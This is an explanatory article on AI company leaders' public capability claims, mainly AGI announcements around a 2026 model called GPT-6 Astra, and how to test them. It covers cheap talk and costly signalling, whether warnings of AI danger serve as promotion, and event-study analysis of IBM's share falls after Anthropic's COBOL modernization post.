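# Public claims by technology leaders about AI capability: their effect on investors and the public, and how to test them

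## What do technology leaders claim about AI, and why is it hard to check?

The heads of the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and of the companies that sell them chips and computing power, regularly make *capability claims*, which are public statements about what an AI system can do now or will be able to do by some date. They make these claims in podcasts and newspaper interviews, on social media, at product launches and on quarterly earnings calls. The best-known speakers include Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX; and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips much of the industry depends on.

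Three terms often come up in arguments about these claims. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Speakers define it differently, so a claim about AGI means little without the speaker's definition. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other or with humans. In the early versions of ARC-AGI, a well-known benchmark, each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. *Hype* is promotion that raises expectations above what the evidence supports, so someone has to check the evidence before calling even a startling claim hype.

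### Five kinds of claim

The simplest kind of claim is about **present performance**. In March 2026 Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Fridman had just defined AGI as an AI that could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang accepted this definition, which few researchers would, and then hedged by pointing out that Fridman had "said a billion" and "didn't say forever".

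Other claims make a **comparison** with a rival's product or with people. Later in the same podcast, after saying that AGI had arrived, Huang put the odds of 100,000 OpenClaw agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". These agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks for a user. The two remarks are compatible under Fridman's definition of AGI, but someone who read only the headline could not have known that.

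A **forecast with a date** can in principle be checked when that date arrives. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* in September 2025 that he would be "very surprised" if, by 2030, there were no models able to do things people cannot. Many forecasts are less specific. Hassabis said in January 2025 that AGI was "probably a handful of years away", which sets no clear deadline. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, which collected several predictions from that winter, described such dates as convenient because they are near enough to tantalise but far enough off that most people will have forgotten the predictions by the time they fall due.

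Leaders also cite **figures about their company's own use of AI**. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said at a Meta developer conference in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the code in some of Microsoft's projects. Such figures sound more precise than talk of AGI, but they are hard to interpret without knowing what counts as "written by software". The total may include both a suggested line ending that a programmer accepted and a whole feature that a programmer handed over to the machine. Leaders sometimes volunteer less flattering evidence. In an interview of 23 August 2026, Altman admitted that he still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps his own to-do lists, although his company makes Codex, an agent that could take over such work. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, treats this inertia as its main theme.

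The last kind of claim is the **warning of danger**. In the same interview, Altman named two fears: that AI becomes so capable that people lose control of it, and that the effort to prevent this concentrates power in a few hands. The first fear presupposes a very capable system, so that part of the warning needs the same evidence as a boast would, even though a warning may sound like the opposite.

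### The parts of a claim

A complete capability claim has six parts. The table lists them alongside a claim by Huang, who wrote on X on 6 September 2026 that AGI had arrived, three days after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model.

| Part | What it settles | Huang's claim |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which model or product, in which version | GPT-6 Astra |
| Task | What the system has to do | "AGI", with no definition |
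| Level of performance | How well, and compared with whom | None given |
| Conditions | The tools, time, money and human help allowed | None given |
| Date | When the claim holds | Now |
| Confidence | How sure the speaker is | A flat assertion |

The second and third rows make the claim untestable. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) tried to check it, together with Brockman's remark that "we're there". But neither man had given a definition, test or threshold, and researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, could only compare Astra's published results with the many tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed one of the newer tests. It consists of ten very different tasks, and success at eight counts as strong evidence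 of generality.

If Astra fails that test, Huang can reply that he never had it in mind, and if it passes a different one, a sceptic can raise the same objection. An outsider who fills in the missing parts of Huang's claim and tests the result is testing their own version of it.

Seemingly minor differences in test conditions can change a result from mediocre to nearly perfect. The ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, ran Astra on the third version of the benchmark, in which the system explores an unfamiliar game-like environment and has to discover the goal. Astra scored 62.7% when the organisation's standard software connected it to the game, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Someone could therefore cite the ARC Prize to report either that Astra has all but solved ARC-AGI-3 or that it falls more than a third short.

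It also matters which system produced a result. Within days of the AGI announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The result is remarkable, but it is weak evidence for what Huang said about Astra, because a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society likewise distinguishes abilities spread over several systems from the abilities of any one of them.

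### Why outsiders struggle to check

The Navier–Stokes case also illustrates the first obstacle, which is that companies often keep their strongest models internal. Altman has said that OpenAI built models more advanced than GPT-5, its main model of 2025, but could not release them because it lacked the infrastructure. Outsiders could not test that statement when he made it, because they had no access to the models and could not see how much computing power OpenAI could spare. A company can publish a model's output, such as a proof, for anyone to examine, but the output does not show how many attempts failed, how much they cost or how much the staff helped.

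Much of the relevant data is also private. Only Microsoft can count the code in its projects. Huang wrote in a September post that 100,000 Nvidia chips had trained Astra; an earlier version, which he deleted, gave the number as 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). A reader outside Nvidia and OpenAI cannot tell which figure is right, and would have had no reason to doubt the 300,000 figure if Huang had left it up.

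For a time, one of OpenAI's definitions of AGI was private. Its public charter of 2018 defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023, the contract between the two companies defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. The public learned of that clause from press reports a year later. The contract no longer depends on the term. When reporters at the Astra launch asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI had become a marketing term.

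Researchers also disagree about what counts as AGI, for reasons that have little to do with marketing. A team at Google DeepMind proposed in March 2026 that an AGI should at least match the median adult in each of ten mental faculties, including memory, learning and social cognition. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues had published a different ten-part scale the year before, on which GPT-5 scored 57%. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots), because people could ask them to do almost anything. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, clarifies part of this disagreement by separating generality from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but barely articulate. Under Agüera y Arcas's definition,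 Huang was right that AGI had arrived, though it had done so several years before he said it. Nobody could yet say whether DeepMind's definition had been met, because several of the proposed dimensions had no published results for Astra.

The word *superintelligence* used to have a clearer meaning, an intelligence beyond the human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name popularized it in Silicon Valley. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gives SI the definition that US law already uses for AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), and it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a better one.

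Some companies adopted the term "SI" (super intelligence) and others did not. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, announced that its product AIForce was now called SIForce. *A Guide to Which AI CEOs Now Say ‘Super Intelligence,’* (Pearl, 2026) lists this among several such changes, which Pearl openly scorns. *AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크* (문, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg spoke of delivering personalised SI to everyone on Meta's results call in October, while Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, kept to "AI". The word alone no longer shows whether Zuckerberg meant more-than-human ability or what everyone called AI in August.

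Some technical terms in AI also have a richer, human meaning, which can make claims that use them hard to test. The first example in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) is "hallucination". Researchers use the word for false or invented output, while most people use it for something that happens in a mind. LaCroix and colleagues cite a headline reporting that Anthropic's chief executive claims AI models hallucinate less than humans. To test that claim, one would have to decide what counts as a human hallucination when the word means a false statement, and which people to compare with the models, on which questions. A speaker can benefit from the richer meaning and fall back on the technical one when questioned. LaCroix and colleagues do not accuse every such speaker of deceit, since the effect requires only an ambiguous word and a mixed audience. They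 argue from examples and do not measure how many listeners are misled.

The remaining obstacle is that AI improves quickly, which makes sceptics' claims outdated more often than enthusiasts'. Early in 2025, Axios listed counting the repeated letters in a long word among the common-sense tasks that AI regularly failed, and described an industry that kept promising imminent breakthroughs that never arrived. In March 2026, Kahn described ARC-AGI puzzles as surprisingly difficult for the best models, in an article that criticised Huang for what he had told Fridman about AGI. The third and hardest version had come out that month. By September, Astra was near the top of the scale with the adapter, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. Kahn's article was fair when it appeared, but anyone who quoted it six months later to show what AI could not do would have been wrong.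 The ARC Prize also warns against taking a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

### From the speaker to the public

Huang's AGI claims of March and September also show how such statements spread. In the March recording, the definition of AGI involved Fridman's billion-dollar company, but social media and headlines left that out and repeated only the claim to have achieved AGI.

The September claim came with no definition, and it spread faster. Among the first to respond were the television stock commentator Jim Cramer, who said Nvidia was winning from the release, and the head of a cryptocurrency company, who called Huang the "most credible referee". US markets were closed until Tuesday for a public holiday. Fortune reported that when they opened, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, the technology investor SoftBank rose 2% and Nvidia fell 2%. These movements do not show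 the effect of Huang's claim, because prices that day also reflected other news, including the release of Astra itself. The AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September, after investors had had two full days to trade on the claim.

In reply to the post, Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, because Nvidia sells the chips that trained Astra, and belief in AGI will increase demand for them. That incentive is a good reason to check the claim, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. Company heads usually have a stake in what they say about AI, and they are also among the few people who have seen the unreleased models. Dismissing every speaker with a stake would mean dismissing Altman's warnings as well as his promises. It is better to look for evidence that does not depend on the speaker, such as the ARC Prize's measurements of Astra.

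## Why do leaders make confident claims, and do they believe them?

Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips, but other leaders have different reasons to sound confident, and the most important is probably the need for money. An AI company has to pay for chips, data centres and staff long before it knows what the finished model will earn, so its investors have to rely on a forecast. After Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) calls this the largest single funding round by a private technology start-up. Leaders also gain personally. Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). A 1% change in the company's value would change the value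 of that stake by about $300 million.

Companies also compete for the few people who know how to train the strongest models. Musk said in court that Google had all the money, computers and talent when he and Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A new laboratory that could not outspend Google could still attract researchers by offering them a grand purpose.

Customers need persuading as well. In *Fictional expectations and the crisis of contemporary capitalism*, the sociologist Jens Beckert (2016) notes that people considering a new product cannot know how much it will satisfy them, so they imagine owning it. He adds that firms exploit this by announcing devices in advance. A business that signs a long contract with an AI supplier is in a similar position, because it is paying partly for models that do not exist yet.

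Confident claims can also influence governments. In May 2023 Altman warned a US Senate hearing about the dangers of AGI, while Marcus told the same hearing that AGI was not close. Altman's warning gave any senator who believed it a strong reason to write rules for future systems and to ask OpenAI's advice on them. Senators who agreed with Marcus had more reason to start with the systems already on sale.

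Competition pushes leaders to make confident claims. If one company promises AGI in two years, a competitor who expects it in ten may lose investors and staff by saying so. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026), South African investigative journalist Marché Arends says that investors fear missing out on a winner-takes-all market, so companies promote their products as hard as they can.

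### How a promise can help to make itself true

Sociologists who study new technologies see bold claims as more than sales talk. A technology usually needs investment before anyone can show that it is useful, and Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations keep such ventures going in the meantime. They study how people use talk about the future to obtain money and cooperation in the present.

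*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) argues chiefly that promises turn into requirements. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) sets out the steps. Someone offers a vague picture of a possible world, and others work out which functions the technology would need to bring it about. Those functions then define a protected space, in practice a funded project with time to work on them. After several rounds the gap between the promise and the technology may shrink, though Borup and Konrad stress that it does not always.

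OpenAI's history fits these steps fairly well. OpenAI promised AGI in general terms in its charter, and its contract with Microsoft turned that promise into a profit target. Such obligations give leaders another reason to sound confident, because once a company has spent money based on a promise, admitting a delay may endanger its next round of funding.

Beckert explains why investors accept such promises. Nobody can calculate the future of a radically new product, so people act on what he calls *fictional expectations*, imagined futures that they treat as real. These expectations may turn out to be true, but nobody can know that when making the decision. Because so much depends on them, companies and governments compete to influence them, and sometimes a statement changes the thing it describes. In July 2012, during the European debt crisis, Mario Draghi, president of the European Central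 Bank, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Interest rates on Greek and Portuguese government debt fell significantly right after the speech, although nothing else about the two countries had changed. The lower rates then made their debts easier to finance.

Confidence alone does not make a prediction come true. Beckert's other example is *Dow 36,000*, a 1999 book that predicted the main US share index would rise from about 10,600 points to 36,000 within six years. In 2005 the index was still below a third of that. Draghi had two advantages that *Dow 36,000* lacked: he was talking about interest rates, which depend heavily on what lenders expect, and he ran an institution that could buy bonds.

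Claims about AI fall somewhere between these cases. Money raised on a promise buys chips and researchers, which help produce better models. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that larger models performed better, a result that Belsunces Gonçalves counts among the reasons people came to believe in AGI. But the attempts this money funds may still fail, because belief cannot make a method work once it has reached its limits.

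When enough attempts fail, expectations can collapse. Borup and Konrad describe *hype–disappointment cycles*, in which a shared expectation grows for years and then more or less suddenly stops attracting and coordinating people. They cite information technology and biotechnology as examples, and add that expectations often grow again afterwards, sometimes with almost the same content.

Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that AGI has escaped this cycle. *Deep hype*, in this account, is overpromising on the scale of a whole civilisation, with the benefits placed in an undefined future, which makes the promises "nearly impossible to verify in the present". Ordinary hype about a product ends when the product disappoints, but talk of AGI can continue because speakers leave so much open that an investor who doubts one version of the promise can move to another. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine areas of uncertainty,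 four of which concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

The argument explains why a vague claim can persist despite so much bad news, but the evidence for it consists of selected statements by leaders. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that the dates leaders give for AGI often shift with funding rounds and competition. Testing this would require collecting each leader's forecasts and checking whether they became bolder before funding rounds, which the paper does not do. Several of the paper's own examples also include dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and in 2025 Hassabis said that it would "begin to happen in 2030". Forecasts with fixed dates cannot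 be put off indefinitely, though people may disagree about whether they have come true.

A deeper problem is that Belsunces Gonçalves first calls the feasibility of AGI controversial and later treats AGI as infeasible. If AGI is impossible, every confident claim about it is hype by definition, regardless of the evidence. That assumption was open to dispute in 2025, and it looks weaker after Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematics from OpenAI's internal model. The theory also fits optimistic and frightening statements, and near and distant dates, equally well, so it is hard to think of a public statement by a leader that would count against it.

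The focus on leaders is a further weakness. Jascha Bareis, a political scientist who co-founded a research group on hype with Belsunces Gonçalves, told Hendrix that "you cannot hype alone". Journalists who want clicks have a reason to repeat Altman's boldest sentence, and Bareis worries that critics also spread it by attacking it. Arends, who belongs to the same group, prefers to ask who started a claim and who should answer for the harm. Neither approach yet shows how much difference a leader's words make. To measure this, researchers would need to compare promises that attracted money with similar promises that did not. If they study only the companies that succeeded, they will credit persuasive founders with successes that had other causes.

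### When should a listener change their mind?

Investors and voters cannot wait for that research, but economics offers a simpler way to think about a single claim. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker gives up nothing to make it, is not bound by it, and cannot be checked at the time. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. For example, an engineer who warns a colleague that a program crashes has no reason to lie. But if the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the statement is true, the listener should hardly change their mind.

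Musk's remark to Laurence Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, comes close to this. In a recording that Hendrix played in March 2026, Musk told Fink that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and "no later than next year". If the prediction is wrong, Musk will lose some credibility with people who remember it, but he will not owe anyone money.

A *costly signal* is an action that benefits the speaker only if their claim is true, or at least if they believe it. Suppose an investor believes there is a 30% chance that a company has built an AI agent able to run a warehouse. An announcement would raise the company's value by $50 million, whether or not the agent works. Any company with this incentive would make the announcement, so the investor learns nothing from it and should keep the estimate at 30%.

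Suppose the company promises to pay its customers $100 million if the agent fails an independent trial. A working agent passes the trial 90% of the time and a faulty one 10% of the time. With a working agent, the company would pay $10 million on average and come out $40 million ahead. With a faulty one, it would pay $90 million on average and end up $40 million behind, so a company that knows its agent is faulty won't make the promise. An investor who hears the promise can therefore be almost certain that the agent works.

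The size of the penalty matters. If *g* is the gain from the announcement, *c* the penalty, and *p* and *q* the chances that a working and a faulty agent pass, the promise separates honest companies from bluffers when

(1 − *p*)*c* < *g* < (1 − *q*)*c*.

With these numbers, the penalty *c* has to be between about $56 million and $500 million. A company still profits from bluffing if the penalty is smaller, and even a company with a working agent is better off saying nothing if it is larger.

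The calculation assumes that companies know whether their agents work. If half of the companies with faulty agents sincerely believe their agents work, they will make the promise too, because a penalty deters only those who know they are bluffing. Among 100 companies, 30 have working agents and 35 are honestly mistaken, so an investor who hears the promise should be only 46% sure that the company's agents work (30 out of 65).

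Spending on AI is limited evidence that leaders believe their own claims. A leader who privately expected AI to stall next year wouldn't build a giant data centre. But leaders mostly spend their investors' money, and the investors may have provided it because of the leaders' forecasts. Treating the forecast and the data centre as separate evidence may therefore count one person's opinion twice.

Leaders' willingness to put their own money into a project is evidence that they believe in it. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Musk in court whether his contributions had come anywhere near $1 billion, Musk replied that "in strict monetary terms" he had given $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. That is less than 4% of $1 billion, but it is still a much better sign that Musk took the project seriously than a speech would have been.

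A listener can also look for *admissions against interest*, statements that harm the speaker if people believe them. Altman's remark that he still copies and pastes by hand is a mild example. A chief executive's statement that the company's technology might kill everyone seems like a far bigger one, but people disagree about whether it counts as an admission at all.

### Are warnings a form of promotion?

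The dispute became heated in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at Anthropic and earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and on 12 September he published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within days (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026, *The men building AI want us to fear it*).

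*'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang told the broadcaster CBS there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He thought it made no sense for the people building AI to also frighten the public about it, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". In the same interview, he admitted that he did not know their motives. He had inferred a hidden motive from the apparent contradiction, without evidence of what it was.

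Another possible explanation for the contradiction is that a leader thinks AI is dangerous, expects others to build it anyway, and prefers to be among the builders. Musk gave roughly this reason for founding OpenAI when he testified that there had been "no counterbalance" to Google. A person can sincerely hold this view, though it may be mistaken or convenient.

A warning could help the person who gives it. A system that might escape human control must be very capable, so the warning advertises the product. It may also win favourable rules. Huang claimed that the companies were really asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have", and Arends argued more generally that frightened people are easy to control. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Worldcoin, Altman's identity and payments project, which is marketed as infrastructure for the age of AI. Through it, Altman sells protection against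 a problem that another of his companies is helping to create.

A real slowdown, however, would delay new models and the income from them, and talk of extinction could put off customers and investors. Share prices fell on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, although the timing alone does not show why. An essay is still fairly weak evidence of what a leader believes as long as it binds nobody. A slowdown that bound every company equally might even benefit a company that was already ahead. The evidence would be much stronger if a company slowed down alone or gave outsiders the power to stop a release. Amodei has proposed independent safety evaluators for the leading companies, and how much they would constrain Anthropic depends on what they could forbid.

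Huang's interests need the same scrutiny. A slowdown would probably reduce chip sales, and in the CBS interview he dismissed the fears that might cause one. If self-interest is enough to discredit Amodei's warning, it also discredits Huang's reassurance. A forecast of "0%" is extreme and needs stronger evidence than a remark about other people's motives.

It is harder to explain Coxon's claims as salesmanship, because he gave up his job at the company whose technology he was describing. He had cited a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics and is often called the godfather of AI, told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knew how to make a sensible one.

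Such statements make it unlikely that executives invented the fear as a marketing device. They are weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because the employees' judgements are not fully independent. Colleagues at an AI laboratory see and discuss the same results, and people who expect powerful AI are more likely to apply for a job there. Anthropic's survey of its own staff, published in October, found them far more optimistic than the public about what AI will soon achieve.

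Samrat X and Sharma sensibly conclude that the executives may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may still be dangerous. Warnings also differ from promises, because someone who promises a product wants the prediction to come true, while someone who warns of a disaster usually hopes to prevent it. If the disaster never happens, the warning may have been wrong, or it may have helped prevent the disaster.

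### Evidence of what leaders privately believe

The most useful evidence of whether leaders believe their claims would be what they wrote in private. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, made some of this writing public. Musk argued that his co-founders had lied to him when he gave money to what was then a non-profit.

The best-known exhibit is Brockman's private notes, which the judge quoted from when she sent the case to trial. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2017 Brockman described a chance "to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

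The notes show that Brockman was thinking about money and control, but not whether he expected AGI soon or thought OpenAI's systems matched the company's claims. He could have wanted a billion dollars and also believed in the mission, since anyone who expected OpenAI to build AGI would also expect a stake in the company to be very valuable. Musk's lawyers chose these passages for his lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* disputes the way their filing quoted the diary, so both sides had an interest in how the notes were read.

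Other evidence in the case bears more directly on what the founders believed. Documents submitted before the trial show that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. OpenAI had no product yet, so the two men cannot have invented their concern to sell ChatGPT. But they did have to attract donors and researchers, and a safer laboratory was an appealing idea. Musk also testified that any profit-making arm was supposed to disappear once somebody had "figured out" AGI. If he remembers correctly, the founders took AGI seriously enough to plan for what would follow. But he was recalling this years later, in a lawsuit that sought as much as $134 billion in damages.

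OpenAI says Musk asked it in early 2017 to send a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's self-driving program. Comparing that private request with his public claims about self-driving cars at the time would be a fair test of his candour, though not a conclusive one, because a manager can ask for help with a program and still expect it to succeed.

For most capability claims no such record is public, and even a complete one would show only whether the speaker was lying. Honest people can still be wrong in a predictable direction. Suppose ten founders sincerely estimate how long it will take to build some system, and their answers range from three years to twenty. If investors prefer the founder who says three, that founder gets the money, the staff and the invitations to speak, so the public hears the most optimistic of the ten estimates from someone who believes it.

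## Do these claims move investors' money?

The founder who promises the earliest date may well win over investors, but this effect has to be measured. One way is to use share prices, because anyone can look up how a price moved after a leader spoke. It is harder to work out how the price would have moved if the leader had said nothing. Economists estimate this with an *event study*, a method simple enough to try on a single day's trading.

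### How an event study works

A share's return for a day is the percentage change in its price. Much of that change usually has little to do with the company, because shares tend to rise and fall together. A researcher therefore starts by working out what the share normally does when the market as a whole moves by a given amount:

expected return = α + β × market return.

Here α (alpha) is the share's average return on a day when the market stands still, and β (beta) is how far the share usually moves, in percentage points, when the market moves by one. The researcher estimates both from several months of earlier trading, stopping a few weeks before the event so that rumours about it do not distort the figures. The *abnormal return* is whatever remains:

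abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Suppose a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. On a day when the market rises 2%, a rise of 3% would be normal for the share, so if it rises 4%, its abnormal return is 1%.

The researcher also has to choose a *window*, the days over which to add up the abnormal returns. A long window captures more of the reaction, because news can leak early and investors may need time to understand it, but it also includes more unrelated news. The formula removes only market-wide movements, so if two things happen to a company on the same day, the researcher sees their combined effect.

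### IBM and the COBOL post

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic published a blog post about COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that banks, insurers and governments still use. Much COBOL runs on mainframes, the large, very reliable computers that IBM sells. IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day, their biggest drop since October 2000, according to Daily Sabah's *IBM shares slump most since 2000 amid Anthropic AI tool shock*.

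The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, can stand in for the market. It fell 71.76 points to 6,837.75, as Choe (2026) reports in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, which is a return of −1.04%. Assume for the sake of the example that IBM had an α of zero and a β of 1. Its abnormal return was then

−13.2% − (0 + 1 × −1.04%) ≈ −12.2%.

A proper study would estimate α and β from IBM's own price history, but the choice of β makes little difference here. A β of 0.5 gives an abnormal return of −12.7%, and a β of 1.5 gives −11.6%. If IBM's abnormal returns normally had a standard deviation of about 1.5% (another assumption), this one was roughly eight times that, which is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

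Other news may also have contributed to IBM's fall. On the Saturday before, President Trump had raised his newest tariffs from 10% to 15%. That affected the whole market, so the formula accounts for it fairly well. It accounts much less well for a widely read scenario from the firm Citrini Research, in which AI exceeds expectations, US unemployment reaches 10% and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak. Newsquawk's *US Market Wrap* (2026) traces the day's fears about AI to that scenario. Citrini did not present it as the most likely outcome, but named software, payments and private lending as vulnerable, and shares in all three fell sharply. The security company CrowdStrike lost 9.8% the same day, after Anthropic had released a different tool that looks for weaknesses in code. IBM's −12.2% therefore reflects both the reaction to the COBOL post and, to an unknown extent, a broader fear about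 AI.

IBM's shares had also been falling for weeks before the post appeared. Vlastelica (2026), in *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*, reports that they lost 27% in February, including that Monday's drop. That implies a fall of about 16% earlier in the month.

One way to reduce the problem is to compare IBM with other technology companies instead of the whole market. Gong (2026) did this in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, using 31 companies. Eight of them, including IBM, sell services or equipment connected with old computer systems. Another sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems, and the remaining seven are large software and cloud companies. Gong used the average return of those seven in place of the market return, and counted days from Tuesday 24 February, the day after the post. The average abnormal returns depend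 heavily on the window:

| Window | Service companies | Banks, insurers and payment companies |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 February | −0.9% | +0.3% |
| 23–25 February | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 19–27 February | −7.6% | −4.8% |

The top row shows almost no change because its window opens after the fall. Subtracting it from the row below gives a change of about −5.5% for the service companies on Monday alone. IBM is one of eight companies, so its fall explains less than two points of that, and investors must have sold the others as well.

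The COBOL post doesn't easily explain the right-hand column. If AI makes old systems cheaper to replace, a bank that owns one should gain, yet on the Monday the banks, insurers and payment companies fell by nearly 3% relative to the software companies. Citrini's scenario explains that fall better, and if it moved their shares, it may well have moved IBM's too.

Gong also scored each company by how often its official filings used words such as "COBOL" and "mainframe". Companies with higher scores did not reliably fall further, although a sample of 31 could easily miss a modest effect. Gong calls the study exploratory, which seems right because eight companies that fall together on one day are closer to one observation than to eight.

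### What Anthropic claimed and what investors had to assume

*COBOL Modernization with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) claims that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can automate the exploration and analysis that take up most of the effort in updating a COBOL system. The agent maps which parts of the code depend on which, documents procedures that nobody remembers and points out risks. Anthropic writes, "With AI, teams can modernize their COBOL codebase in quarters instead of years." Engineers still choose what to move first, design the new system and judge whether the tests are good enough.

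This claim is fairly precise compared with Huang's remarks about AGI, because it specifies a tool, a task and a rough speed. But Anthropic does not describe a finished migration or say how long one took, so a reader cannot tell how large a system a team could update "in quarters".

Even if the claim is entirely true, a large loss for IBM depends on several more assumptions. Customers who update their code would also have to leave the mainframe soon, and IBM would have to fail to earn the lost money back by selling them something else.

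IBM disputed the first of these assumptions the same day. In *Lost in Translation*, Thomas (2026), who runs IBM's software business, argues that translating code is a different job from replacing the platform it runs on. A bank that leaves the mainframe has to redesign its data, replace the software that processes transactions and match the old system's reliability, and translating the code accomplishes none of this. Thomas adds that roughly 40% of COBOL runs on Windows, Linux and other systems outside the mainframe, and that better AI tools give customers a reason to do more on IBM's machines.

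Thomas has a commercial interest in mainframes, so the argument deserves the same caution as Anthropic's post. But one of the examples supports Anthropic's narrower claim that AI speeds up the analysis of old code. A social insurance organisation used IBM's AI assistant to find superfluous COBOL code, and cut the time from about eight hours to nearer 30 minutes. Oreskovic (2026) points out in *IBM gets a taste of the Anthropic treatment* that IBM was already selling AI tools for this kind of work. The two companies disagree more about what customers will do afterwards than about what AI can do with COBOL.

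Investors could mark IBM's shares down without being sure that customers would leave. A shareholder who thought the post made a 60% loss in IBM's value 20 percentage points more likely could reasonably mark the shares down by 12% (0.2 × 60%). Another shareholder might reach the same price by being certain of a 12% loss. The abnormal return is the same in both cases, and neither calculation is evidence that Anthropic's claim is true.

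### IBM's second fall

On 14 July 2026, IBM's shares fell 25%. Sataua (2026), in *'We did not adapt and move quickly enough'*, calls this the worst one-day decline in the company's 115-year history. The trigger was *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors* (2026), in which IBM's chief executive gave early results for the second quarter. Revenue rose only 1%, to $17.2 billion. Software revenue grew 5%, while revenue from infrastructure, which includes mainframes, fell 7%.

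Krishna explains this differently from the investors who sold in February, so it does not by itself prove them right. According to *IBM Shares Plummet On Q2 Earnings Warning* (Whiting, 2026), the letter says clients spent the last weeks of June buying servers, storage and memory, because these were scarce and about to become more expensive. Krishna had expected some of this buying, but not how much, and added that worries about cybersecurity had distracted clients. He also admits in the letter that IBM "faltered" and that large deals failed to close on time.

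AI may also have contributed to this in another way. Axios' *This "will rattle many"* (2026) describes companies shifting spending from conventional software to data centres and the use of AI models. One analyst told Sataua that rising AI-related costs were squeezing technology budgets, and another said that a delayed mainframe sale hurts IBM twice, because mainframe sales also lead to software sales.

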